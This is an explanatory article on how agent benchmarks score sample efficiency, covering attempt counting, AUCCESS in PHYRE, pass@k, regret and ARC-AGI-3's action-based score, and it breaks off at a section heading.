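# Sample efficiency as an evaluation criterion for agents

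## What sample efficiency means and how it is scored

Sample efficiency is how little interaction with a task an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose two agents face the same puzzle and each may try it up to 100 times. One solves it on its second try, and the other on its ninetieth. A benchmark that records only whether an agent succeeded would score them equally, so to distinguish them it must also record how many tries each agent needed.

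Counting tries requires deciding what counts as one try and what number to enter for a puzzle that an agent never solved. Tries are also only part of an agent's learning cost, which is all the interaction, computation, money and time it uses to reach a given performance.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and observing what follows. The environment is whatever responds to the agent, such as a game or a website. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and may receive a reward, a number rating the outcome (often 1 for success and 0 for failure). The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. A simulator is software that computes how the environment responds.

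### Units of counting

Benchmarks count four main kinds of event. A frame is one image on a video game's screen. An action is a single move. An attempt, or trial, is one complete try at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or a step limit. A simulator query is one request for a simulator to run a proposed action or plan and return the outcome.

An action, a simulator query and an attempt are sometimes the same thing. In *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019), the agent places one or two balls in a simulated physics puzzle and then watches what happens. Placing the balls counts as one of each.

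Counts of frames, actions and attempts usually differ. Atari agents commonly hold each chosen action for four frames, so the frame count is about four times the number of actions chosen. The gap between actions and attempts is wider and less regular. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents six attempts at each task in two environments. Each attempt allows up to 15 interactions in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and up to 128 in MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks. Six attempts therefore allow up to 90 interactions in WebShop and 768 in MiniWoB.

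Multiplication converts a number of attempts into a number of actions only if every attempt has the same length. Attempts tend to end early, on success or on a fatal mistake, so the number of actions per attempt depends on the agent as well as on the task. Even a large number of short attempts may not achieve what one longer attempt can. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. An agent with a search tool must first look up who the director is and then look up that person's nationality. With two searches per attempt, it can answer the question in one attempt. With one search per attempt, it can try a thousand times and still fail, unless the model already knows the answer or guesses it. Zhai and colleagues therefore set separate budgets for the number of attempts and for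 the rounds of interaction within each attempt.

### Five families of score

Once a benchmark has settled on a unit, most scores start from one number per task. Take attempts as the unit. An agent gets at most $T$ attempts at each of $N$ tasks and stops at its first success. In the notation of Bai and colleagues, $T_i^*$ is the attempt on which the agent solves task $i$, and $T_i^* = T+1$ if it never does. The success curve is the share of tasks solved within $t$ attempts:

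$$s(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[T_i^* \le t]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

*Success at a fixed budget* is one point on this curve, SR@T $= s(T)$. It is easy to read, but the choice of $T$ can determine which agent scores higher, because curves can cross. Bai and colleagues ran an agent on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts. In one condition the agent saw its own written reflections on earlier failures before every retry, and in another it retried without them. Reflection was ahead by one or two percentage points after two, three and four attempts, but behind after five, 49% to 50%. The 95% interval for that last difference runs from −5 to +3 points, so neither ordering is firm, but SR@3 alone would give a different winner from SR@5 alone.

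*Area under the success curve* avoids picking one point by averaging all of them:

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s(t)$$

A task solved early contributes to every later term. With a budget of 100 attempts, the two puzzle-solvers from the opening score 0.99 and 0.11. PHYRE's score, AUCCESS, is a version that gives more weight to early attempts.

*Experience needed to reach a threshold* is the smallest $t$ for which $s(t) \ge p$, where $p$ is a fixed success rate. Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have argued for years over whether to fix the budget or the target. The performance guide *COCO* (2016), written for a platform that tests such algorithms, describes a fixed budget as a vertical line through the graph of progress and a fixed target as a horizontal one. It favours a fixed target because a count of evaluations can be interpreted directly: "half as many evaluations" means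 much the same on any problem, while "ten points better" may not. However, an algorithm may never reach the target. The general description of the platform, also titled *COCO* (2016), treats the runtime in that case as undefined but at least as large as the number of evaluations already used.

*Average attempts to success* is the mean of $T_i^*$. Whether that mean includes the unsolved tasks turns out to matter a great deal.

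*Ratio to a reference player* divides the amount of interaction a reference player, usually a human, needs for a task by the amount the agent needs. If a person needs 20 actions and the agent needs 80, the ratio is 0.25. RHAE, the score of the interactive puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, is of this type. Ratios have no unit, so a benchmark can average them over short and long tasks without the long ones dominating the average. However, every score depends on who the reference player was. If that player had taken twice as many actions, the agent's ratio would double.

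These families can give very different results. In the table below, both agents have a budget of 10 attempts. One agent solves a tenth of the tasks, always on the first attempt, and never solves the rest. The other solves every task, always on attempt 5. The reference player in the last row takes two attempts per task, and an unsolved task earns a ratio of zero.

| Score | Solves 10% of tasks, on attempt 1 | Solves all tasks, on attempt 5 |
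|---|---|---|
| SR@10 | 10% | 100% |
| Area under the curve | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Attempts to reach 50% solved | not reached | 5 |
| Average attempts, solved tasks only | 1 | 5 |
| Average attempts, censored | 10 | 5 |
| Average ratio to reference | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The average over solved tasks puts an agent that fails nine tasks in ten ahead of one that fails none. The trouble is that it covers different tasks for different agents: the easiest tenth for one, the whole benchmark for the other. An agent could even improve its figure by giving up on everything hard. The censored average repairs this by entering each unsolved task as one more than the budget, here 11, which gives $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 11 = 10$ against 5. (Threshold scores have a milder form of the same problem. Ask for 10% solved instead of 50%, and the first agent wins, 1 to 5.)

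The 11 is a placeholder for a number nobody observed. The true number might have been 12, or the agent might never have succeeded. Increasing the budget to 100 raises the weaker agent's censored average from 10 to 91, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Censored averages from benchmarks with different budgets are therefore not comparable.

The censored average measures more than speed. It equals $T + 1 - T \cdot A$, so it carries exactly the same information as $A$, the unweighted area under the curve, and both depend heavily on which tasks an agent solves at all. On WebShop with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Bai and colleagues' method for planning retries lowered the censored average by 0.65 attempts compared with simple retrying. They attributed 0.64 of this to changes in which tasks the agent solved within the budget and 0.01 to faster success on the tasks that both methods solved.

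### Learning between attempts and drawing independent samples

A score called pass@k looks almost the same as SR@T, and the two are easy to confuse. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, a language model that writes programs. They drew $n = 200$ programs for each of 164 problems, counted the number $c$ that passed the problem's tests, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ programs would pass:

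$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-program selections that contain no correct program. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct one, so pass@2 is 0.5. The obvious shortcut, putting the observed success rate of 0.25 into $1-(1-p)^2$, gives 0.44, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

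Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred samples each. Every sample started from the same prompt and Codex learned nothing between samples, so the gain came entirely from drawing more of them.

When an agent learns between attempts, its chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. If an agent has a 20% chance on each of five independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. If it learns from each failure, so that its chances are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, that probability rises to 93%. If it instead draws the wrong conclusion from its first failure and its chance drops to 10% on each later attempt, the probability is 48%, lower than if it had remembered nothing. These three probabilities are the agent's expected SR@5 in each case. For an agent that retries the same task without memory of earlier attempts,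 the expected SR@T equals pass@k with $k = T$. The difference between a learning agent's SR@T and that baseline measures how much learning helped or hurt.

Chen and colleagues' formula for estimating pass@k treats samples as interchangeable, but a learning agent's attempts are not, since the fourth depends on the first three. The experimenter therefore has to run whole sequences of attempts and count how many succeed within k attempts. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of language models that prove theorems, uses "pass@4" for independent draws and "sequential pass@k" for adaptive ones. It also does not treat ten runs on one theorem as equivalent to runs on ten theorems.

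*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared independent draws with sequential attempts, in which the model sees its earlier answers and some feedback on them. Across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, success within five attempts under one protocol correlated fairly well with success under the other (a rank correlation of 0.68). Much of that agreement comes from the first attempt, which is the same in both. For the gains from attempts two to five alone, the correlation was −0.08. The gap between the best and worst models also differed between protocols, going from 33 points to 7 on a test of instruction-following and from 11 points to 52 on a coding test. The sample is fairly small, and the feedback often disclosed part of what the grader was checking, so some of the sequential gain comes from extra information rather than better learning. Still, pass@k is evidently a poor guide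 to how well a model uses feedback on later attempts.

Pass@k is also a poor guide to training. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated draws from the current policy and neither predicts nor limits what the agent could do after further training.

### Relatives in learning theory

Reinforcement learning theorists counted samples long before these benchmarks existed. *Curious Explorer* (2021) gives their general definition of sample complexity as the smallest number of samples after which the probability of an error of size $\epsilon$ or more falls below $\delta$. The threshold is set by $\epsilon$ and the level of confidence by $\delta$. A sample may be an episode or a single timestep, so the problem of units appears here too.

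Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that never stops acting, for which there is no clean line between training and test. At each step, compare the reward the agent can expect from here on with the most that any policy could expect. His *sample complexity of exploration* is the number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than $\epsilon$:

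$$\#\{\,t : V^{A_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \epsilon\,\}$$

Here $V^{A_t}(s_t)$ is the expected value of the agent's behaviour from its current state and $V^*(s_t)$ is the best possible value. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) explains that the tolerance $\epsilon$ is there because experience is always limited, so a learner can never be entirely certain which policy is best. Kakade proved that a suitable algorithm can, with high probability, keep this count below a fixed limit however long it runs.

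*Regret* adds up the size of an agent's reward shortfalls instead of counting them. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it after $T$ steps as $T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$, where $\rho^*$ is the best achievable average reward per step and $r_t$ is the reward the agent collected at step $t$. They wanted to judge performance during learning, not only the final policy. For their algorithm, regret grows roughly with the square root of $T$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

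The two measures can rank learners differently. One mistake of size 1 and a hundred mistakes of size 0.01 produce the same regret, but with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the exploration count is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that, in medicine, a regret bound does not distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. A count of $\epsilon$-sized errors, on the other hand, allows an algorithm to stay $\epsilon/2$ short of optimal forever. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee both a finite count, for small enough $\epsilon$, and an average regret that tends to zero in every environment. They propose bounding the count for all values of $\epsilon$ at once, much as a success curve reports results for all budgets.

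The censored average is a kind of regret. Regret here is the reward an agent misses compared with an ideal player who always succeeds, where each attempt gets 1 for success and 0 for failure. If we assume that an agent that has solved a task once could repeat the solution, its average regret over the budget is the censored average minus one.

All of these counts depend on how the agent can access its environment. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) assumes a generative model, which is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a sample of what happens next. At the other extreme, Kakade's hardest setting gives the agent one continuous run of experience with no resets. In his intermediate setting, the agent can reset to a starting state drawn from a fixed distribution but must play forward from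 there, which is close to what most benchmarks mean by an attempt.

An agent with a generative model can need far fewer steps than one that has to play from the start. Suppose the difficult decision in a game comes at move 40. With a generative model, the agent can test ten options there with ten queries. Without one, it has to make 39 moves before each test, about 400 moves in all, and in an unpredictable game it may not reach the same position twice. Kakade notes that a generative model reduces the problem of exploration to deciding which states to sample. For this reason, Bai and colleagues forbid their agents to restore an intermediate state and exclude LATS, a tree-search method that does so, from their comparison. A single LATS search can test several branches that an agent without that ability would have to play out as separate attempts.

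## The case for counting attempts, and the PHYRE benchmark

Counting attempts makes a benchmark harder to run and its scores harder to explain. Researchers have still argued for it on the grounds that success alone is weak evidence of how well an agent learns, and that attempts in the physical world are expensive.

### Skill and the experience behind it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the fullest version of the argument about learning. It considers a program that only stores situations together with good responses. In a new situation, the program copies the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited play of a video game, a developer can store enough situations for the program to play superbly, but it still copes with anything unfamiliar no better than it did at the start. Chollet concludes that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like,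 either with training data or with hand-written knowledge of the task.

His main example from practice is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

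People tend to take skill as a sign of intelligence because in humans it usually is. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it and could presumably have learned many other things the same way. That inference fails for Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, because its engineers worked out how a machine could play chess and programmed it to do so.

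Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the tasks' generalization difficulty. He measures all three against the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long when written from scratch.

*Priors* are what the system has before training. If a programmer could reuse any part of the untrained system and then had only 800 bits left to write, the system's priors for this task would be 0.2.

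*Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. If the data from one step would reduce the remaining 800 bits to 750, that step adds 0.05. A step that repeats something the system has already learned adds nothing.

*Generalization difficulty* measures how far the test departs from the training. It is the fraction of the 1,000 bits the programmer would still have to write if they could borrow from the simplest program that does perfectly on the training situations, as well as from the untrained system. The difficulty is zero if that program already passes the test.

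For each task, the formula comes down to

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Under Chollet's measure, a system scores highly if it becomes highly skilled at tasks that demand real adaptation, while starting with little relevant knowledge and receiving little relevant information. Chollet weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a learner that reaches the required skill only some of the time loses credit. He then averages over tasks, giving more weight to those the evaluator values more.

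Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with the same generalization difficulty and priors of 0.2, but one used 0.3 of experience and the other 0.8. Their denominators, priors plus experience, are 0.5 and 1.0. The formula therefore gives the first system twice the second's score, although both would score the same on a test of final skill.

Experience in this formula is an amount of information rather than a number of attempts. An attempt that returns a full recording of what happened can supply far more information than one that returns only "failed". But no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate Chollet's quantities exactly, and benchmark designers need something they can count. Attempts are a reasonable stand-in when agents start with similar knowledge and get the same kind of feedback from each attempt. Chollet describes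 a fast learner that absorbs in ten steps what a slow learner absorbs in a hundred. He counts ten steps of experience for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one, which matches a count of steps to success.

His advice for practical comparisons follows the same lines. The evaluator should choose systems with similar priors, fix a level of skill that all of them can reach, and see which gets there with the least experience. (His own benchmark, a set of grid puzzles called ARC, caps experience instead of scoring it. A test-taker gets about three worked examples of each puzzle and three tries, and the score is simply the share of puzzles solved.)

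Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of general AI, warns that a test built on Chollet's definition could measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he accepts that task performance is the right measure when the task, exactly as specified, is all that anyone wants from the system.

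The case for counting attempts can withstand these objections because it does not require a definition of intelligence. It requires only that fast learning is worth measuring and that final success does not measure it. The concern about narrow puzzles is harder to answer, because an agent may learn quickly on one narrow set of puzzles and slowly on everything else, and counting its attempts on those puzzles would not reveal this.

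### The price of an attempt

The practical argument for counting attempts doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. A failed attempt in a simulator takes only a little computation, but in the real world it takes time and may use up materials or break something. If a robot arm needs 30 seconds for each attempt to pick up an object, ten attempts take five minutes and 10,000 take about three and a half days. A method that needs 10,000 attempts could be useless in a workshop even if it eventually succeeds every time.

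Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other things that a learner might economise on, and notes that in many settings a system that learns from less information also saves energy and runs fewer risks. However, the practical argument for counting attempts assumes that they are all roughly equal in expense and risk. If one attempt means nudging a block and another means crashing a drone, the number of attempts is a poor guide to the total expense or risk.

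### Frostbite

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game, to illustrate the argument about learning. The player jumps between moving ice floes, and each jump onto an active floe adds a piece to an igloo. The player must finish the igloo and get inside before time runs out, while avoiding bears, birds and the water.

Lake and colleagues compared a professional gamer with the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that learned Atari games from the screen image and the score. The DQN had matched or beaten human performance on 29 of 49 games, but it did particularly badly on Frostbite, scoring less than 10% of what the gamer did. The gamer had practised each game for about two hours. The DQN had trained on 200 million frames of each, or about 924 hours of play, and went over each frame about eight more times in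 training.

Later versions of the DQN reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, so the second nearly matched the gamer's final skill. But the 83% version's learning curve looks nothing like a person's. After two hours of play it had reached less than 3.5% of the gamer's score, compared with about 1.5% for random play. It reached 19% after 116 hours and about 46% after 231 hours.

Two of the authors then tried the game themselves, after watching an expert on video for two minutes. One scored 7,810 points after 15 minutes of practice and the other 6,710 after no more than 20. The professional had averaged 4,335. This was an informal test with two players, on a game where the DQN was known to be weak, so the exact ratio between human and machine means little. But the gap between minutes and hundreds of hours is far too large to be explained by who was playing.

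A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game after years of solving related problems, whereas the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was another way of making their point: "People never start completely from scratch." They argued that machines need to be able to apply old knowledge to new tasks.

Chollet's formula instead counts whatever a person already knows about moving objects, hazards and video games as priors, which are in the denominator. By his definition, then, the hours of play exaggerate the human advantage. They show that people need far less practice at Frostbite, but not how much of that difference comes from learning better and how much from prior knowledge.

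### How a PHYRE attempt works

Lake and colleagues had to assemble their comparison from published learning curves and their own play. PHYRE, which Bakhtin and colleagues released in 2019, makes the number of attempts part of the score. Its puzzles take place in a two-dimensional world where balls, bars and jars fall, roll and collide. In every puzzle, the goal is to make one particular object touch another for at least three seconds. Each attempt has four steps.

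1. The agent receives an image of the starting scene, with colours marking the objects it has to bring together.
2. It adds a ball, choosing the position and the size. (If the ball would overlap something, the simulator rejects the action and PHYRE does not charge for it.)
3. The simulator runs until the agent has reached the goal or time is up. The agent cannot intervene.
4. The agent learns whether it succeeded, and can look at images of what happened. After a failure the scene resets and the agent may try again, up to 100 times in all.

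The puzzles require more precision than they appear to. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) shows a puzzle that the agent solves by placing a ball so that it knocks another off a platform. The attempt fails if the agent places the first ball slightly further to the left or makes it too small.

PHYRE has two tiers. In PHYRE-B the agent places one ball by choosing three numbers, two for its position and one for its radius. In PHYRE-2B it places two balls and so chooses six numbers, which makes a lucky guess much rarer. Bakhtin and colleagues designed the tasks so that random placement would need on average at most 10,000 attempts in PHYRE-B and 100,000 in PHYRE-2B.

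Each tier has 25 templates, and each template has 100 tasks that share a design but differ in the size and position of the objects. PHYRE has two kinds of test. In the within-template test, the agent trains on some tasks from every template and then faces new tasks from the same templates. In the cross-template test, it trains on 20 templates and faces tasks from the other five. Bakhtin and colleagues repeat each test on ten different splits of the tasks and report the average. Agents can practise on the training tasks without limit, and this practice does not count towards the score.

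### How AUCCESS weights early attempts

PHYRE's main score, AUCCESS, is a weighted average of the success curve. If $s_k$ is the percentage of tasks solved within $k$ attempts, then

$$\text{AUCCESS} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k\, s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k}, \qquad w_k = \log(k+1) - \log k$$

When the weights are added, the intermediate logarithms cancel. The first three sum to $(\log 2 - \log 1) + (\log 3 - \log 2) + (\log 4 - \log 3) = \log 4$, and the first $n$ sum to $\log(n+1)$. The first ten attempts therefore account for $\log 11 / \log 101$ of the total, or about 52%. The first attempt alone accounts for 15%, slightly more than the last fifty combined. The score can also be pictured as the area under the success curve when the number of attempts is on a logarithmic axis.

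An agent that solves every task on exactly its $k$-th attempt scores $1 - \log k / \log 101$:

| Every task solved on attempt | AUCCESS |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 85.0 |
| 5 | 65.1 |
| 10 | 50.1 |
| 20 | 35.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts lowers the score by 15 points, so needing two attempts instead of one lowers it as much as needing 100 instead of 50.

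This can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks on the first attempt and never solves another. Agent B solves 10% on the first attempt and no more until attempt 10, when it reaches 95% and stays there. A's success curve is flat, so its AUCCESS is 60. For B, the first nine attempts carry $\log 10 / \log 101$ of the weight, or 0.499, and the rest carry 0.501. Its AUCCESS is $0.499 \times 10 + 0.501 \times 95$, or about 52.6.

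| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 5 attempts | 60 | 10 |
| Success at 10 attempts | 60 | 95 |
| Success at 100 attempts | 60 | 95 |
| Unweighted area under the curve | 60 | 87.4 |
| AUCCESS | 60 | 52.6 |

B is well ahead on the unweighted area, so A wins because of the logarithmic weighting, not because attempts are counted. A's win also depends on the budget. With a budget of 1,000 attempts and both curves flat after the tenth, the first nine attempts would carry only a third of the weight and B would win, 66.7 to 60. Under the original budget, B would also win if its breakthrough came on attempt 6 instead of attempt 10.

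Whether A should win depends on why one is counting attempts. Logarithmic weights suit someone who considers halving the number of attempts equally impressive at any scale. They fit the practical argument less well. If every attempt costs a laboratory the same amount, cutting 100 attempts to 50 saves fifty times as much as cutting two to one, yet AUCCESS treats the two improvements as nearly equal. The unweighted area is the better summary for the laboratory.

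Using Chollet's rule about fixed thresholds would avoid having to choose a single winner here. A needs one attempt to solve half the tasks, and B needs ten. B also needs ten to solve 90% of them, but A never solves that many.

### The baseline agents

Bakhtin and colleagues tested five agents. RAND places balls at random. MEM tries a large set of random placements on the training tasks, ranks them by how many tasks each one solves, and at test time tries them in that order, starting with the most successful. PHYRE's DQN is a neural network that takes the scene and a proposed placement as input and predicts whether the placement will work. It scores 10,000 candidate placements and tries the most promising ones first. MEM-O and DQN-O are versions that also update during the test, after each task they finish.

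These are the cross-template results, in per cent:

| Agent | PHYRE-B, AUCCESS | PHYRE-B, success at 10 | PHYRE-2B, AUCCESS | PHYRE-2B, success at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 13.0 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| MEM | 18.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MEM-O | 22.8 | 20.1 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| DQN | 36.8 | 34.5 | 23.2 | 22.4 |
| DQN-O | 56.2 | 58.2 | 39.6 | 41.6 |

On PHYRE-B, continued learning during the test raised the DQN's AUCCESS on unseen templates from 36.8 to 56.2. The version that kept learning, DQN-O, scored from 37 to 69 depending on which five templates were held out, but it beat the plain DQN on all ten splits. In the within-template test, where the templates were already familiar, the plain DQN scored 77.6 on PHYRE-B and 67.8 on PHYRE-2B, and further learning brought no gain.

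Ranking the agents by success at ten attempts instead of AUCCESS hardly changes their order. The only changes are on PHYRE-2B, where RAND and MEM swap places in both the cross-template and within-template tests. In the cross-template test, MEM leads on AUCCESS (3.7 to 2.6), but RAND leads on success at ten attempts (2.2 to 1.9). In the within-template test, RAND leads on AUCCESS (3.6 to 3.2), but MEM leads on success at ten attempts (3.4 to 3.2). All four gaps are within the reported spread across splits.

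That spread is a rough guide, since much of it comes from some splits being harder for every agent. Split by split, MEM's lead on cross-template AUCCESS looks fairly steady. It scores higher on nine of the ten splits and practically ties on the other. RAND's within-template lead holds on only six of ten. Both agents solve only about 3% of tasks, so comparing them is a poor test of whether the choice of score matters. That choice did not change the ranking of the stronger agents.

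A bigger gap between these results and the argument for counting attempts is that none of the five agents learns from a failure while still working on the same task. MEM and the DQN draw up a list of placements and work through it, and MEM-O and DQN-O revise their methods only between tasks. The number of attempts is therefore the position of the first working placement on the agent's list. AUCCESS here measures how good the agent's guesses are before it has tried anything on the task, which is useful to know but different from how quickly it learns from mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues say that their agents are sample-inefficient because they do not use the images of earlier attempts, and list this among the things to fix.

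DQN-O does learn from its attempts, but the benefit shows up on later tasks. Even its figure for success at ten attempts reflects learning from up to 100 attempts at each earlier task. Measuring its performance with a true limit of ten would have required a separate run. The experimenters chose not to do a separate run for every possible budget, to save computation.

### Scores after 2019

Later work on PHYRE mostly tried to improve the agent's predictions. Girdhar and colleagues trained networks to forecast how a scene would unfold and used the forecasts to judge each placement. Their agent achieved an AUCCESS of 80.0 within templates and 40.3 across them on PHYRE-B. They reported beating all earlier work, but their comparison included the plain DQN and omitted DQN-O, which had scored 56.2 across templates the year before.

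Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, found that most publications also used the plain DQN as their baseline. The best PHYRE-B scores they could find as of December 2023 were 86 within templates and 56 across them. They report that within-template puzzles took very few attempts on average, while puzzles from unseen templates often took ten or more. Only one later group had tackled PHYRE-2B, and its cross-template score of 24 was well below DQN-O's 39.6.

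The 56 comes from *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its agent was a standard image classifier that classified placements as working or not directly from the starting scene, without forecasting what would happen next. Its score of 56.3 looks level with DQN-O's, and it reached that score without learning during the test. However, the two scores may not be comparable. Li and colleagues list Girdhar and colleagues' model at 52.6 across templates, 12 points above the ten-split average that Girdhar and colleagues reported, so the test splits or procedures probably differed. The safest reading is that within-template scores clearly rose between 2019 and 2023, but cross-template scores may not have.

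Li and colleagues also gave a classifier eight frames, one second apart, showing what the simulator would do after each placement. AUCCESS rose to about 95, both within and across templates. When they replaced the simulator's frames with a neural network's forecasts, the advantage disappeared. An agent that could run the simulator privately would therefore look almost perfectly sample-efficient, because only the attempts it submitted would count. Bakhtin and colleagues had foreseen this shortcut and discouraged it as against the spirit of the benchmark.

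### Human attempts in the Virtual Tools game

The Virtual Tools game appeared in the same year as PHYRE and resembles it closely. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum designed it to study people and described it in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2019). The player tries to get a red object into a green area by choosing one of three oddly shaped objects and placing it in the scene. The physics then runs, and after a failure the player can reset the scene and try again.

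Allen and colleagues recruited 94 people and gave each of them 14 levels. Participants could move on once they had solved a level or spent two minutes on it. On average they solved 81% of the levels and used 4.5 attempts per level. Across levels, the average number of attempts ranged from 1.5 to 9.4, and the share of participants who solved the level ranged from 31% to 100%.

The researchers then built a model to reproduce these numbers. It has three parts:

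- *Sample.* The model thinks of placements above or below objects that can move, since those are the ones likely to have an effect.
- *Simulate.* It runs each idea four times in an internal physics engine with some randomness in the collisions. If an idea looks good enough, the model tries it for real. If it has gone through about five ideas without finding one, it tries the best so far.
- *Update.* It shifts its later ideas towards placements that worked well, whether in its internal simulations or in real attempts.

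Across the first 20 levels, the model averaged 4.24 attempts and people averaged 4.48. Levels that took people more attempts also tended to take the model more, with a correlation of 0.71. Allen and colleagues also compared whole success curves and found that on many levels the model's share of solutions grew at about the same rate as people's.

The attempt counts helped them work out which parts of the model mattered. Removing any one of the three parts made the fit to the human curves significantly worse, and the reduced models typically needed more attempts. They also replaced the built-in ideas and the simulator with a DQN trained on 4,500 randomly generated levels. It used the most attempts of the plausible alternatives and solved levels at a rate barely above chance. A second experiment, with ten new levels and 50 new participants, mostly confirmed the results without any retuning.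 But on those levels, removing the update step no longer made a reliable difference, so the evidence that people learn from one attempt to the next as the model does is weaker than the evidence for simulation.

The close match in attempts also depends on simulations that the count leaves out. The model can run about twenty simulations in its own physics engine before each real attempt, four for each of about five ideas. Allen and colleagues argue that people do something similar in their heads. By the PHYRE paper's standards, an agent with such an engine would violate the spirit of the benchmark.

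The two projects also differ in what they count as a good result. On one Virtual Tools level, the model quickly finds that an object placed underneath a container will tip it over. Most people need many more attempts because they try to knock it over from above, which is harder. Solving the level sooner would raise the model's score in PHYRE, but Allen and colleagues considered it a flaw because they wanted the model to need as many attempts as people do.

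## Counting actions against a human reference in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It compares the number of actions machines and people need, whereas Allen and colleagues counted people's attempts in order to test a theory of how people think. The benchmark's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), is highest for agents that need no more actions than a person does. Chollet co-founded the foundation and designed the benchmark, which follows his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill.

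### Games without instructions

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 turn-based games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On its turn it can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo its last move. Nothing changes until it acts, so fast reflexes are no advantage. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the official tests at launch, ARC Prize told the agent only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to reply.

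The agent has to complete at least six levels in order in each game. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and anything close to an existing game so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible. To rule out luck, they also required that a program pressing keys at random for a million moves fail every level after the tutorial. About ten members of the public then tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level.

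ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and held back the other 110. It tests commercial models over the internet on 55 of these, the semi-private set, and reserves the remaining 55 for a competition. Official scores come from the semi-private set, whose games are harder than the public ones.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent first sees each hidden game during the scored run, so the moves it makes to learn how the game works count as much as the moves it makes to win. PHYRE, by contrast, let agents practise on training tasks before the count began.

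### One number for four resources

ARC Prize says an intelligent agent would economise on data, time, computation and risk, and it deliberately uses the number of actions as a single measure of all four, for several reasons it gives. An agent that blindly tries everything uses many actions, so the count penalises brute force. An agent that takes fewer actions visits fewer states, so it learns from less data and has fewer chances to lose a life or its progress. The count also works for both people and machines, since both press keys.

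These reasons apply to data and risk much better than to time and computation. An agent can think for an hour before a move, on any amount of hardware, without changing its action count. ARC Prize partly concedes this by plotting each score on its leaderboard against the run's cost in dollars.

### What counts as an action

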